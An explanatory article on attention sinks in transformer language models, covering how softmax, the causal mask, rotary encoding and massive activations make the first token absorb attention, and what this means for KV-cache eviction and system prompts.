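# Attention sinks and the influence of opening tokens on language models

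## How a language model reads its context

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. A model produces each token using only what it learned in training and the text so far, which is called its context. Many of a model's internal components put most of their attention on the first token, even when it is a meaningless marker. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. Developers also place their standing instructions, called the system prompt, at the start of the context. These instructions can influence a whole conversation, though their effect often weakens as the conversation grows.

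"Attention" has a much narrower technical meaning in a language model than in everyday use. Whether a model follows its opening because it attends to its opening depends on that technical meaning.

### One token's way through the network

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The original transformer was a translation system, with an encoder that processed the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. Modern language models are called "decoder-only" because they keep only the decoder. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the version used in Meta's Llama models, which has strongly influenced other open models such as Qwen and Mistral.

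In the context "The cat sat", the model uses a lookup table called the embedding table to turn the token "sat" into a vector, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama 2 7B. This vector starts the residual stream at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a running sum of the original embedding and the output of every layer so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it.

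Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, followed by a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) concludes from this that the residual stream is the only channel through which the parts of a model communicate, across layers and across positions. Information from "cat" can reach "sat" only through an attention head.

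Llama 2 7B has 32 such heads in each of its 32 layers, all working in the same way with different learned weights. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices and gets three shorter vectors. The names give a rough idea of their jobs: the query stands for what would be useful at this position, the key for what this position has to offer, and the value for what the head passes on if it attends here. For "sat", the head takes the dot product of the query with the key of each available token, which means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up. The more the two vectors point the same way, the higher the score. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. In symbols, for position *i*:

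$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here *q*, *k* and *v* are the query, key and value vectors, *d* is the number of coordinates in the query, *a*ᵢⱼ is the attention weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, and *o*ᵢ is the output. Vaswani and colleagues divide by √*d* because the dot product of two random vectors with *d* coordinates of variance 1 has variance *d*, so vectors with more coordinates would tend to produce larger scores. They suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where gradients are very small, which leaves little signal for training.

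Another matrix converts the head's output back to full width, and the model adds the result to the residual stream at "sat". The feed-forward block then widens the vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer), applies a simple non-linear function and narrows it again. The model adds this output to the stream too. The next layer repeats these steps on the updated vectors. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at "sat" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a second softmax converts those scores to probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the context and starts again.

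### Why a head cannot abstain

Suppose that, after the division, the query at "sat" gives "The", "cat" and "sat" scores of 0, 2 and 1. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the three exponentials.

| Token | Score | Exponential | Weight | Weight if every score is 10 lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| cat | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
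| sat | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| Sum | | 11.107 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

If the values in one coordinate are 1, 4 and −2, the head's output in that coordinate is 0.090 × 1 + 0.665 × 4 − 0.245 × 2 = 2.26.

The last column of the table shows that lowering every score by ten, so that the query matches nothing, leaves the weights unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The exponentials are always positive and the division makes the weights add up to 1, so a head must spread its attention over the available tokens even when none of them is relevant. If all the scores are equal, the head writes the plain average of the values into the residual stream.

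The weights have to sum to 1, but a value vector can be close to zero. A head can therefore add almost nothing to the stream by putting nearly all its weight on a token with such a vector.

### The causal mask

The sums in the formula run only over positions up to *i*, a restriction called the causal mask. During training, a transformer predicts the next token at every position of a text at once, and without the mask it could use the very token it has to predict. In practice, the program sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero.

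The first token can attend only to itself, so it has a single attention score, and the softmax of a single score is always 1. The first position therefore gives all its attention to itself in every head of every layer. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the state at this position depends, at any depth, only on the first token's own embedding. If a model's contexts all start with the same marker, the state at that position is the same in every conversation and carries no information about the system prompt that follows. Because tokens cannot attend to later ones, the states at the system prompt's positions also do not depend on what the user asks afterward.

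Under the causal mask, more positions can attend to early tokens than to late ones. In a context of 1,000 tokens, all 1,000 positions can attend to the first token, 501 can attend to the five-hundredth, and only the last position can attend to the last token. Early tokens therefore have more chances to contribute in every layer. How much a trained model uses those chances has to be measured, because the mask determines only which tokens each position can attend to.

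### Normalisation, rotary encoding and the KV cache

Before each block takes its input from the residual stream, a normalisation step rescales a copy of the vector at each position. Llama uses RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of the number of coordinates. This gives the vectors at all positions the same length, and learned weights then scale each coordinate separately. When one coordinate is far larger than the rest, the others shrink almost to zero, so the normalised vector is nearly the same whatever their original values were.

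The steps described so far don't account for the distance between tokens. Llama and many other models use rotary position encoding, which groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Rotation doesn't change the lengths of the vectors, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes, and the formula in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) shows that, for a given query and key, the score then depends only on the distance between their positions. Rotary encoding therefore doesn't label the first position as first. For a query at position 500, it encodes only that the first token is 499 positions back. Gu and colleagues prove that if a context consists of one repeated token, a model with this encoding has identical states at every position.

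Because of the mask, the keys and values of earlier tokens never change as the context grows, so the program stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. At each step it computes only the new token's query, key and value. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the context, and *Stateful KV Cache Management for LLMs* (2025) reports that it takes up about 1 GiB for 2,048 tokens in Llama 2 7B, or half a megabyte per token. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) observes that an entry that stays in the cache can contribute to every later attention step. If the program discards an entry to save memory, no later step can attend to that token.

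### A chat as a sequence of tokens

A chat window shows separate messages from separate parties, but the network receives them as one input. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", in which special control tokens mark where each message begins and ends and who it is from.

Meta's *Llama 3.1* documents one such layout. The sequence opens with a BOS token, which marks only the start of a text. A header follows, made of an opening marker, the word "system" and a closing marker. The system prompt comes after this header. In Meta's sample, it starts with two lines of dates, followed by the sentence about being a helpful assistant. An end-of-turn marker closes the message. The user's question comes next, with its own header and end-of-turn marker, and then an assistant header, after which the model writes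 its reply. That reply and the user's next message are added to the end of the sequence, so the system prompt stays at the front and gets further from where the model is writing.

So the system prompt is near the start of the context, but it usually doesn't begin at the first token, and its exact position varies. Llama 4 keeps the same order, as Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* shows. The sample dialogue in Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* opens with a marker for the start of a turn, followed by the word "system". In the format that OpenAI published for its gpt-oss models, the system message gives the model's identity, a date and a level of reasoning effort, and the developer's instructions come in a second message, dozens of tokens into the context. All of these layouts begin with a control token. An ordinary word can come first when someone gives plain text to a model that has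 no BOS token, but in a deployed chatbot, a finding about the first token does not necessarily apply to the system prompt.

### Weight, influence and obedience

Three quantities are easy to run together here, and experiments on one of them often get quoted as evidence about another.

Each attention head computes its own weight on the first token at each position. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found large weights on the first token even when the input was random tokens. They also found that the first token's value vectors were much smaller than those of other tokens. A token can therefore receive most of a head's attention and contribute little to its output. For example, if the first token has an attention score of 4 and three other tokens score 0, the first takes 95% of the weight. If its value vector is zero, the head's entire output comes from the three tokens that share the remaining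 5%. A map of attention weights shows only where a head attends. Elhage and colleagues point out that what the head copies from there is a separate computation, with separate learned matrices.

Influence is how much the output changes when the content at a given position changes. It is measured by editing that content, running the model again and comparing the outputs. In one example from Hugging Face's guide, a system prompt tells a small model, Zephyr 7B, to answer in the style of a pirate. When the user asks how many helicopters a person can eat in one sitting, the reply begins "Matey, I'm afraid I must inform ye". If the prompt specified a courtroom lawyer instead, the reply would presumably change from its first word. Direct attention weight can understate influence as well as overstate it, because information also travels in stages. A head in an early layer may copy the pirate instruction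 to a position in the user's question, and a head in a later layer may pick it up from there. The position where the reply is being written could then carry the instruction while giving almost no weight to the system prompt.

Continued obedience means that a model keeps following an instruction over time. If the pirate conversation ran to fifty replies, we could measure it by counting how many of the later replies still sounded like a pirate. Researchers call a fall in that number instruction drift. An instruction can have a strong influence on a model and still fail. For example, a system prompt that forbids any mention of a rival firm puts the firm's name into the context, which may make the model more likely to mention it. A model may also behave as instructed without being influenced by the instruction. If told to be polite, it may stay polite for fifty replies because it would have been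 polite anyway.

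## What attention sinks are and how they are measured

### From separators in BERT to the first token

Four years before anyone used the term "attention sink", researchers found large attention weights on meaningless tokens in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. BERT has no causal mask, so every position can attend to the whole text. Its input format puts a separator token after each passage. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs through the model and recorded the attention weights in all 144 heads. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to the separators. Most inputs were 128 tokens long and contained two separators, so an even spread would have given them about 1/64 of the attention.

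Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to a separator works as a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. For example, one head in layer 8 linked direct objects to their verbs, and at words that weren't nouns it mostly attended to a separator. They also computed how much a small change in each attention weight would change BERT's predictions, and found that from layer 5 on, changing the attention to separators made very little difference. They had first considered that the separators might gather a summary of the passage for other heads to use. In that case, attention from the separator positions should have been spread broadly over the passage, but more than 90% of it went to the separators.

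That calculation covers only small changes, not the complete removal of such a token. In the summer of 2023, Guangxuan Xiao, then an intern at Meta, was trying to make language models handle conversations longer than their training texts. The KV cache grows with every token, so the obvious way to save memory was to keep only the most recent tokens. According to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, the output turned into nonsense as soon as the first tokens left the cache, even though these were often just a start marker or a word like "the". Xiao plotted the attention weights in Llama 2 and found large weights on those tokens in most layers. The term "attention sink" comes from graph theory, where a sink is a node with connections coming in and none going out.

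### Why dropping the first tokens breaks the model

In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) measured the damage using perplexity, a standard score for how well a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. They ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, with a cache that could hold 1,024 tokens.

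| Cache contents | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Last 1,024 tokens | 5158.07 |
| First 4 tokens and last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4 tokens, and last 1,020 | 5.60 |

The model did almost as well with four line breaks as with the book's own first four tokens, so Xiao and colleagues concluded that the tokens' position mattered more than their meaning. But line breaks aren't a neutral substitute. They often become sinks in the middle of a text too, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies. The test shows that the model didn't need the original words, but it doesn't show that any token would have worked.

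The collapse itself follows from softmax. Suppose a head gives 80% of its weight to the first token and shares the other 20% among the rest. Evicting the first token removes its exponential from the denominator, which shrinks to a fifth of its former size, and every other weight becomes five times as large. In the notation used earlier, the new weights are

$$a'_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - a_{i1}}$$

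so a sink with 99% of the weight would leave the others a hundred times larger. Because the first token's value vector is usually small, the head had been adding little to the residual stream. It now adds about five times as much, all of it from tokens that matched its query poorly. The same thing happens in many heads at once, and each layer passes its distorted output to the next.

The oldest token left in the cache doesn't take over as the sink, because its key and value were computed when other tokens came before it, and cached entries don't change. In small models that Gu and colleagues trained with a sliding window, the sink formed on the first token of the text but typically not on the first token of a later window. Xiao and colleagues also avoided the collapse by recomputing every state in the window for each new token, which makes the oldest remaining token a true first token but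 is very slow.

Removing the opening tokens raised perplexity much less in some models than in Llama 2. The next table gives perplexity on 400,000 tokens of books, by the number of opening tokens that Xiao and colleagues kept.

| Model | None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
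| Llama-2-7B | 3359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |

Only Llama-2-7B gained much from keeping more than one opening token. Xiao and colleagues suspected that models spread the sink over several tokens when their training texts have no consistent first token. Meta had put a BOS token before each paragraph of Llama 2's training data but then cut the data into chunks, most of which began with an arbitrary token. To test this, Xiao and colleagues trained two models of 160 million parameters, one of them with a special sink token at the start of every training text. That model needed only the sink token to reach a perplexity of 18.01. Without it, perplexity rose to 1235, compared with 27.87 for the ordinary model without its opening tokens. A fixed first token thus gathers the sink in one place and makes the model depend on it more. It is less clear why Falcon, MPT and Pythia recovered with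 a single ordinary token.

### StreamingLLM

Xiao and colleagues' remedy, StreamingLLM, permanently keeps the first four tokens in the cache, along with a rolling window of recent tokens. It numbers tokens by their place in the cache instead of their place in the original text. If the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 and the model is processing token 9, StreamingLLM numbers these eight tokens from 0 to 7. With rotary encoding, it stores the keys unrotated and rotates them at each step to match their current places in the cache. The distance between any two tokens therefore never exceeds the length of the cache and stays within the range used in training.

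With this cache, perplexity stayed stable over 4 million tokens in Llama 2, Falcon, MPT and Pythia models, and generating each token was up to 22 times as fast as when the window was recomputed. Xiao and colleagues also tested chat models on a continuous stream of school science questions. Llama-2-70B-Chat answered 91.37% of the easier set correctly, compared with 91.29% when it answered each question separately. With a plain window of recent tokens, it got 0.12% of the stream right. MIT HAN Lab reports that Intel, Hugging Face and NVIDIA had added the method to their software by January 2024.

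StreamingLLM doesn't give the model any memory of the text it drops, and Xiao and colleagues say that it does not extend the context length. In one of their tests, accuracy held up reasonably well as the input approached 120,000 tokens, but the answer was always only 20 lines before the question.

A chatbot built this way could lose its instructions and remain fluent. In the Llama 3.1 chat layout, the first four tokens are the BOS token and the three tokens of the system header. Once the conversation outgrew the window, the cache would still hold those four tokens but none of the system prompt's text. The states of later tokens might retain some information from the prompt until those tokens also left the window.

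### The sink rate

Llama 3.1 405B has 16,128 attention heads, far too many to inspect one at a time. Gu and colleagues therefore proposed a summary figure. For each head *h* in each layer *l*, they average the attention weight that all *T* positions in a text give to the first token:

$$\alpha^{(l,h)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a^{(l,h)}_{i1}$$

The sink rate is the percentage of heads for which this average exceeds a threshold ε. With *L* layers of *H* heads each,

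$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{100}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\alpha^{(l,h)} > \varepsilon\right]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Gu and colleagues use a threshold of 0.3 and texts of 64 tokens.

A model with four heads might have average attention weights on the first token of 0.95, 0.85, 0.5 and 0.1. Its sink rate would be 75% at a threshold of 0.3 and 50% at a threshold of 0.8, while its mean weight on the first token would be 60%.

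Text length also affects the measurement. A head that spread its attention evenly would give the first token a weight of 1 at the first position, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on. These weights average 0.07 over 64 positions but 0.21 over 16, which is not far below the 0.3 threshold even though the head has no sink. Gu and colleagues found that sink rates tend to fall as texts get longer, especially at high thresholds. They say there is no principled way to find the best threshold, and chose 0.3 because it was fairly strict without being too sensitive to length.

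Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, used a much stricter threshold of 0.8 on three sizes of Llama 3.1. The sink rate was 46% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% for the 70-billion and 78% for the 405-billion. Gu and colleagues report 99% for Llama 3 8B, but they used a threshold of 0.3, so the two results don't conflict. Barbero and colleagues describe the result for the largest model both as 80% of the heads and as almost 80% of the attention, but their table gives the share of heads. If 78% of the heads give the first token more than 0.8 of their weight, its share of all attention is at least 62%, and could well be higher.

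Other researchers report that share directly. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) calls it "sink mass" and leaves out the first position, which can only attend to itself. The paper cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a model with 15 billion parameters, in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer. The survey by Su and colleagues instead defines a sink as a token whose total attention received is a large multiple of the average, for example 1,000 times. The attention weights from each position add up to 1, so the average token also receives a total of 1, and a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer can't contain a sink at that threshold.

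### Which inputs produce a sink

Gu and colleagues measured the sink rate on natural text, on tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and on a single random token repeated 64 times.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.00% | 70.29% | 62.28% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.49% | 75.21% | 0.00% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.47% | 90.13% | 0.00% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.02% | 91.23% | 0.00% |

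The tests with random tokens show that most heads can have a sink even when neither the first token nor the text after it is meaningful, which the tests with line breaks had not established. In Mistral-7B, however, the sink rate fell by 22 percentage points with random tokens.

The zeros in the last column have to do with how the models encode position. Gu and colleagues proved that a model with rotary encoding has identical states at every position of a text that repeats one token, so nothing sets the first token apart and the attention spreads out. GPT2-XL is different because it adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. When Gu and colleagues swapped the vectors for positions 1 and 5, still with a repeated token, the sink rate fell from 62% to 1% at position 1 and rose to 58% at position 5.

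A single different token can bring the sink back in some models. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) repeats the test with one odd token among the copies, such as "cat" among many instances of "home". The share of heads with a sink at the first position rose from zero to 68–80% in Llama-2-7B and 42–55% in Qwen2-7B, but stayed near zero in Pythia-1B.

The kind of text seems to matter less, though the evidence is mixed. Gu and colleagues found similar sink rates across 17 sources, including legal opinions, computer code and emails. In *The Singular Anchor*, Khalil found that GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models gave the first token the most attention in short texts and the least in code. Both results can be true because a head's average attention to the first token can drop from 0.9 to 0.6 and still count as a sink under a threshold of 0.3. The higher attention in short texts is also expected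 from the way the average is calculated.

Chat training makes little difference to the sink rate. The rate was 99.02% in the base version of LLaMA3-8B and 98.85% in the version trained to follow instructions, and it changed by less than one point in the two sizes of LLaMA2 that Gu and colleagues tested. In Mistral-7B it fell more, from 97% to 88%. The base models had strong sinks before they were trained to follow a system prompt, so a high sink rate is not evidence that a model will follow one.

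### When sinks appear in training

To find out what causes sinks, Gu and colleagues trained many small Llama-style models of about 60 million parameters, usually on 5 billion tokens over 20,000 steps. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Models trained with the standard setup had a final sink rate of 18%, far below that of the large public models. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) follows two Pythia models through 143,000 steps and also finds that sinks develop early and persist.

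The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment in training, strongly affected the sink rate. Doubling it from the standard value raised the sink rate to 32%. Cutting it to a quarter of the standard value lowered the sink rate to 3%, or to 6% when the model trained for four times as many steps to compensate. The longer-trained model predicted new text slightly better than the standard one (a validation loss of 3.67 against 3.73), so in models this small, fewer sinks didn't mean worse predictions.

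Weight decay, a penalty that pulls a model's parameters toward zero, raised the sink rate up to a point. The rate was 15% with no penalty, 18% at the standard strength of 0.1 and 41% at 0.5. At 5.0 it was practically zero, but the penalty was so strong that the model learned little. Models trained on only 50 or 100 million different tokens, repeated many times, also had sink rates below 1%. Batch size made no clear difference.

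A model trained on ordinary text puts its sink on the first token, but Gu and colleagues also moved the sink by changing the same positions in every training text. When they replaced the first two tokens with random ones, the sink shifted mostly to the second position. When they put the same fixed token in the second or third position, the sink formed there in about 69% of heads and vanished from the first position.

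Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths. Those trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, and those trained on longer texts had many more, even though all of them saw the same total number of tokens. When every training text began with a BOS token, the finished model had a sink rate of 91% with the token present and 0.05% without it. Removing the token also raised perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900, a collapse much like the one in Xiao's cache. A model trained without a BOS token didn't need one and had a sink rate of 65%.

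### Newer models and other kinds of sink

The sink varies in strength with depth. For Qwen3-4B on texts of up to 64 tokens, *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports a sink rate of 70% across all layers except the first and 85% from layer 16 onward. In this model the sink becomes prominent only after layer 7. A single figure for a whole model therefore combines early layers that have hardly any sink with later ones where nearly every head has one.

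It can also miss sinks that form later in a sequence. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, examined long chains of reasoning on mathematics problems from 11 model families. In a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 behaved normally up to layer 22 and then became sinks. These secondary sinks form on uninformative tokens, draw less attention than the first token and last for 2 to 22 layers. They appear in the middle layers, where the sink on the first token is weakest. Wong and colleagues found them in the Qwen families but not in Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or CodeLlama.

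Few measurements exist for the longest contexts. Rizwan and colleagues point out that published sink figures for large models stop at 128,000 tokens, while Kimi K3, an open model with a million-token context, was released with only benchmark scores. Measuring a sink also requires access to the attention weights, so outsiders can't do it for closed models such as those behind ChatGPT.

Sinks also form on later tokens and in models other than chatbots. In BERT, some of the deepest heads attend mostly to periods and commas, and the survey by Su and colleagues reports sinks on punctuation and other words of little meaning in modern language models. In vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, sinks tend to form on plain background, and models that combine images and text can have sinks in both. Image generators based on diffusion, which start from noise and refine it step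 by step, have sinks mainly in their middle layers. Diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in the same way, have sinks that move during the process, and removing them does only minor damage. Gu and colleagues measured a sink rate of 88% in the attention layers of Jamba, which make up 4 of its 32 layers. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) adapts the sink rate to Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no attention heads, by working out how much each token contributes to the model's internal channels.

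## How the network builds a sink at the first position

Most large models have a sink on the first token even when the text is random, so something other than meaning must set the first position apart. In Llama-style models, the causal mask creates a small difference at that position, which rotary encoding can't do because it encodes only the distances between tokens. The first few layers make this difference enormous, and the attention heads in later layers have queries that match the result.

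### An output with nothing mixed in

At the first position, each head has only one token to attend to, so its output is that token's value vector. At later positions, the output is an average of several value vectors. An average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves, because their differences partly cancel.

In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues estimate the size of this effect with a simplified model. They assume that every value vector has length 1 and the same cosine similarity, α, to one shared direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The rest of each vector is random. The expected squared length of a head's output at position *i* is then

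$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert o_i \rVert^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^2$$

where *a*ᵢⱼ is again the attention weight. At the first position the only weight is 1, so the expected squared length is 1 for any α. Now take α = 0.5 and a later token that spreads its attention evenly over ten positions. Each weight is 0.1, and the squares add up to 0.1. The expected squared length is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325, which corresponds to a length of about 0.57. With an even spread over 100 positions, the length falls to about 0.51.

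Real models show the same trend, but less sharply. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Peng and colleagues measured an average output length of 0.87 at the first position, 0.82 at the second, 0.66 at the ninth and 0.59 at the sixty-fifth. In Llama 3.2 1B, the lengths at the first two positions differ by only 1%, so length alone would be a poor way to pick out the first token.

The direction of the output matters too. Sun and colleagues point out that the attention weights at the first position never vary, so the attention block there applies the same linear map to the token's vector in every prompt. They argue that this map turns almost any token's vector toward one particular direction, to which a later block responds strongly. To see how general the effect is, they put each vocabulary token at the first position. In Llama 2 7B, 99.65% of the 32,000 tokens developed the extreme values described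 below, and in Qwen2.5 7B 98.4% did. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose embeddings had hardly moved from their starting values. Tokens that developed extreme values at the first position rarely did so at later positions.

### From a faint signal to a massive activation

Massive activations are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream at a few tokens. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes values thousands of times larger than the median, in the same few coordinates for every input. In Llama 2 7B, the first token's vector has ordinary values until the feed-forward block of the second layer, which adds the extreme ones in a single step.

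Llama's feed-forward block widens its input twice, with a "gate" matrix and an "up" matrix. It passes the gate result through a function called SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. It then multiplies the two results coordinate by coordinate and narrows the product with a "down" matrix:

$$\text{FFN}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}h)\big)$$

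The input *h* enters this product twice, so the output can grow with the square of the input. Sun and colleagues call the block a "directional quadratic amplifier". They found that SiLU hardly changed the first token's numbers in this block of Llama 2 7B, and they leave it out of the analysis. Each output coordinate is then a quadratic function of *h*. For the few coordinates that spike, one term of that function far outweighs the rest:

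$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

Here *s* is a vector of length 1, the trigger direction, and *λ*ₖ is the gain for coordinate *k*. Normalisation has already given *h* a length of 64 (the square root of 4,096), so the output depends on the angle between *h* and *s*. Raising their cosine similarity from 0.05 to 0.5 raises the dot product from 3.2 to 32 and its square from about 10 to 1,024, so a tenfold increase in similarity produces a hundredfold increase in output. All the spiking coordinates have nearly the same trigger direction, so they spike together and in almost fixed proportions.

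Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, identified the weights responsible. The widened vector in this block has thousands of coordinates, often called neurons, and number 7890 has exceptionally large gate and up weights. The first token's vector aligns with the gate weights and produces a huge value when multiplied by the up weights, while later tokens' vectors produce small values with both. Nearly all of this neuron's down weights are close to zero, but a few are large, including the one for coordinate 2533 of the residual stream, so the neuron's output goes almost entirely into those few coordinates.

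The same process can explain the sinks on periods and line breaks. Sun and colleagues found that in early layers many heads at these tokens attend mostly to the token itself, whatever came before it. The heads' outputs are therefore almost as unmixed as those at the first position, and the same feed-forward block amplifies them.

### What sets off the spike

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute part of this account. SiLU left the spiking token's numbers roughly unchanged in only one of the six models they examined. They also traced the spike to a single coordinate of the block's input, number 894 in Llama 3.2 1B. In one text of five random tokens, this coordinate was 8.8 at the first token and between about −0.8 and 1.0 at the other four. They then fed vectors of random numbers into the block, and the output spiked when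 they moved the largest number to coordinate 894 but not when they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742.

The two accounts are similar. Mao and colleagues prove that the output still grows with the square of the input coordinate once that coordinate is large, and a single coordinate is one possible trigger direction. In Llama 3.2 1B, too, one neuron produces nearly all of the effect. The accounts differ mainly in how they treat the coordinate's sign. A plain square is the same for 8.8 and −8.8, but SiLU suppresses negative gate values, so the coordinate sets off a spike only when it is very positive in some models and only when it is very negative in others.

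The normalisation step before the block also contributes. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, located the jump in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B. In earlier layers, normalisation scaled the first token's vector about as much as the others. In layer 7, the first token's vector came out much longer because its values were concentrated in the coordinates with the largest learned weights. The feed-forward block then did most of the amplifying.

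### Normalisation makes the spike a constant

Each attention block normalises its input, which shrinks the non-spiking coordinates of a spiking token almost to zero. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates is 1,000 and the rest are 1 or −1. After RMSNorm, and before the learned weights, the large coordinate is 63.9 and the rest are 0.06 or −0.06. Doubling the large coordinate to 2,000 barely changes the normalised vector, giving 64.0 and 0.03 or −0.03.

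Sun and colleagues found that the cosine similarities between the vectors of different spiking tokens in Llama 2 7B varied before the amplifying block and were close to 1 after it. The learned weights then reduce the large coordinates to a moderate size. When Li and colleagues measured the first token's normalised vector in the next layer, coordinate 2533 had a magnitude of only 1.26, but this was still about 260 times the average magnitude of 0.0048.

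Once a spike is large enough to drown out the other coordinates, making it larger therefore adds little. Sun and colleagues trained a series of Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. In the standard version, the largest activation was 3,818 and 46% of heads had a sink. Without weight decay, the largest activation rose to 12,275 and the share of heads with a sink fell to 34%.

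A long vector also changes direction less during training. Peng and colleagues show that if an update adds a small vector at right angles to the existing one, the change in the normalised vector is inversely proportional to the existing vector's length, so the same update turns a vector ten times as long a tenth as far. Heads in later layers can therefore learn to match a direction that hardly changes.

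### Short keys that match many queries

A head makes the first token's key by multiplying this nearly constant vector by its key matrix. If only coordinate *c* is large, the result is approximately one row of that matrix, multiplied by a constant:

$$k_{\text{first}} \approx \pm\sqrt{d}\,\gamma_c\,(W_K)_{c}$$

where *d* is now the number of coordinates in the residual stream and *γ*_c is the learned normalisation weight. With several large coordinates, the key is a fixed mixture of several rows. In practice, Sun and colleagues found that the keys of spiking tokens vary along only one or two dimensions, although a head in Llama 2 7B has 128. Each head thus has nearly the same first key in every conversation, apart from the rotation that encodes position.

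Gu and colleagues observed that the first token's keys tend to be short, like its value vectors. A short key can still get a high score because the dot product depends on the angle between the query and the key as well as their lengths. Suppose a query has length 20. The first token's key has length 5 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the query, while the other keys have length 15 and a similarity of 0.1. The dot products are 90 and 30. After division by √128, the scores are 7.95 and 2.65, so the first token gets about 200 times the weight of any other token. If the context has 100 other tokens, the first token gets two-thirds of the total weight.

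The queries therefore have to point toward the first key whatever the current token is. In the third layer of Llama 2 7B, Li and colleagues compared the first key in each head with the main direction of that head's query matrix. In heads where the two aligned well, nearly all tokens gave the first key a positive score. Sun and colleagues similarly found that queries lay closer to the first key than to the other keys in heads with a sink, but about equally far from both in heads without one.

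A head needs enough dimensions to keep the first key apart from the others. When Sun and colleagues gave each head 8 dimensions instead of 128, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46% to 4%. This also reduced the total size of the attention blocks, so they ran a second series with the total held constant. There, 11% of heads had a sink when there were 512 heads of 8 dimensions each, and 52% did when there were 16 heads of 256 dimensions each. Neither their formulas nor those of Li and colleagues include rotary encoding. Rotary encoding rotates the first key relative to the query as the distance between them grows, and the formulas don't explain how the two still match over thousands of tokens.

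### How late layers remove the spike

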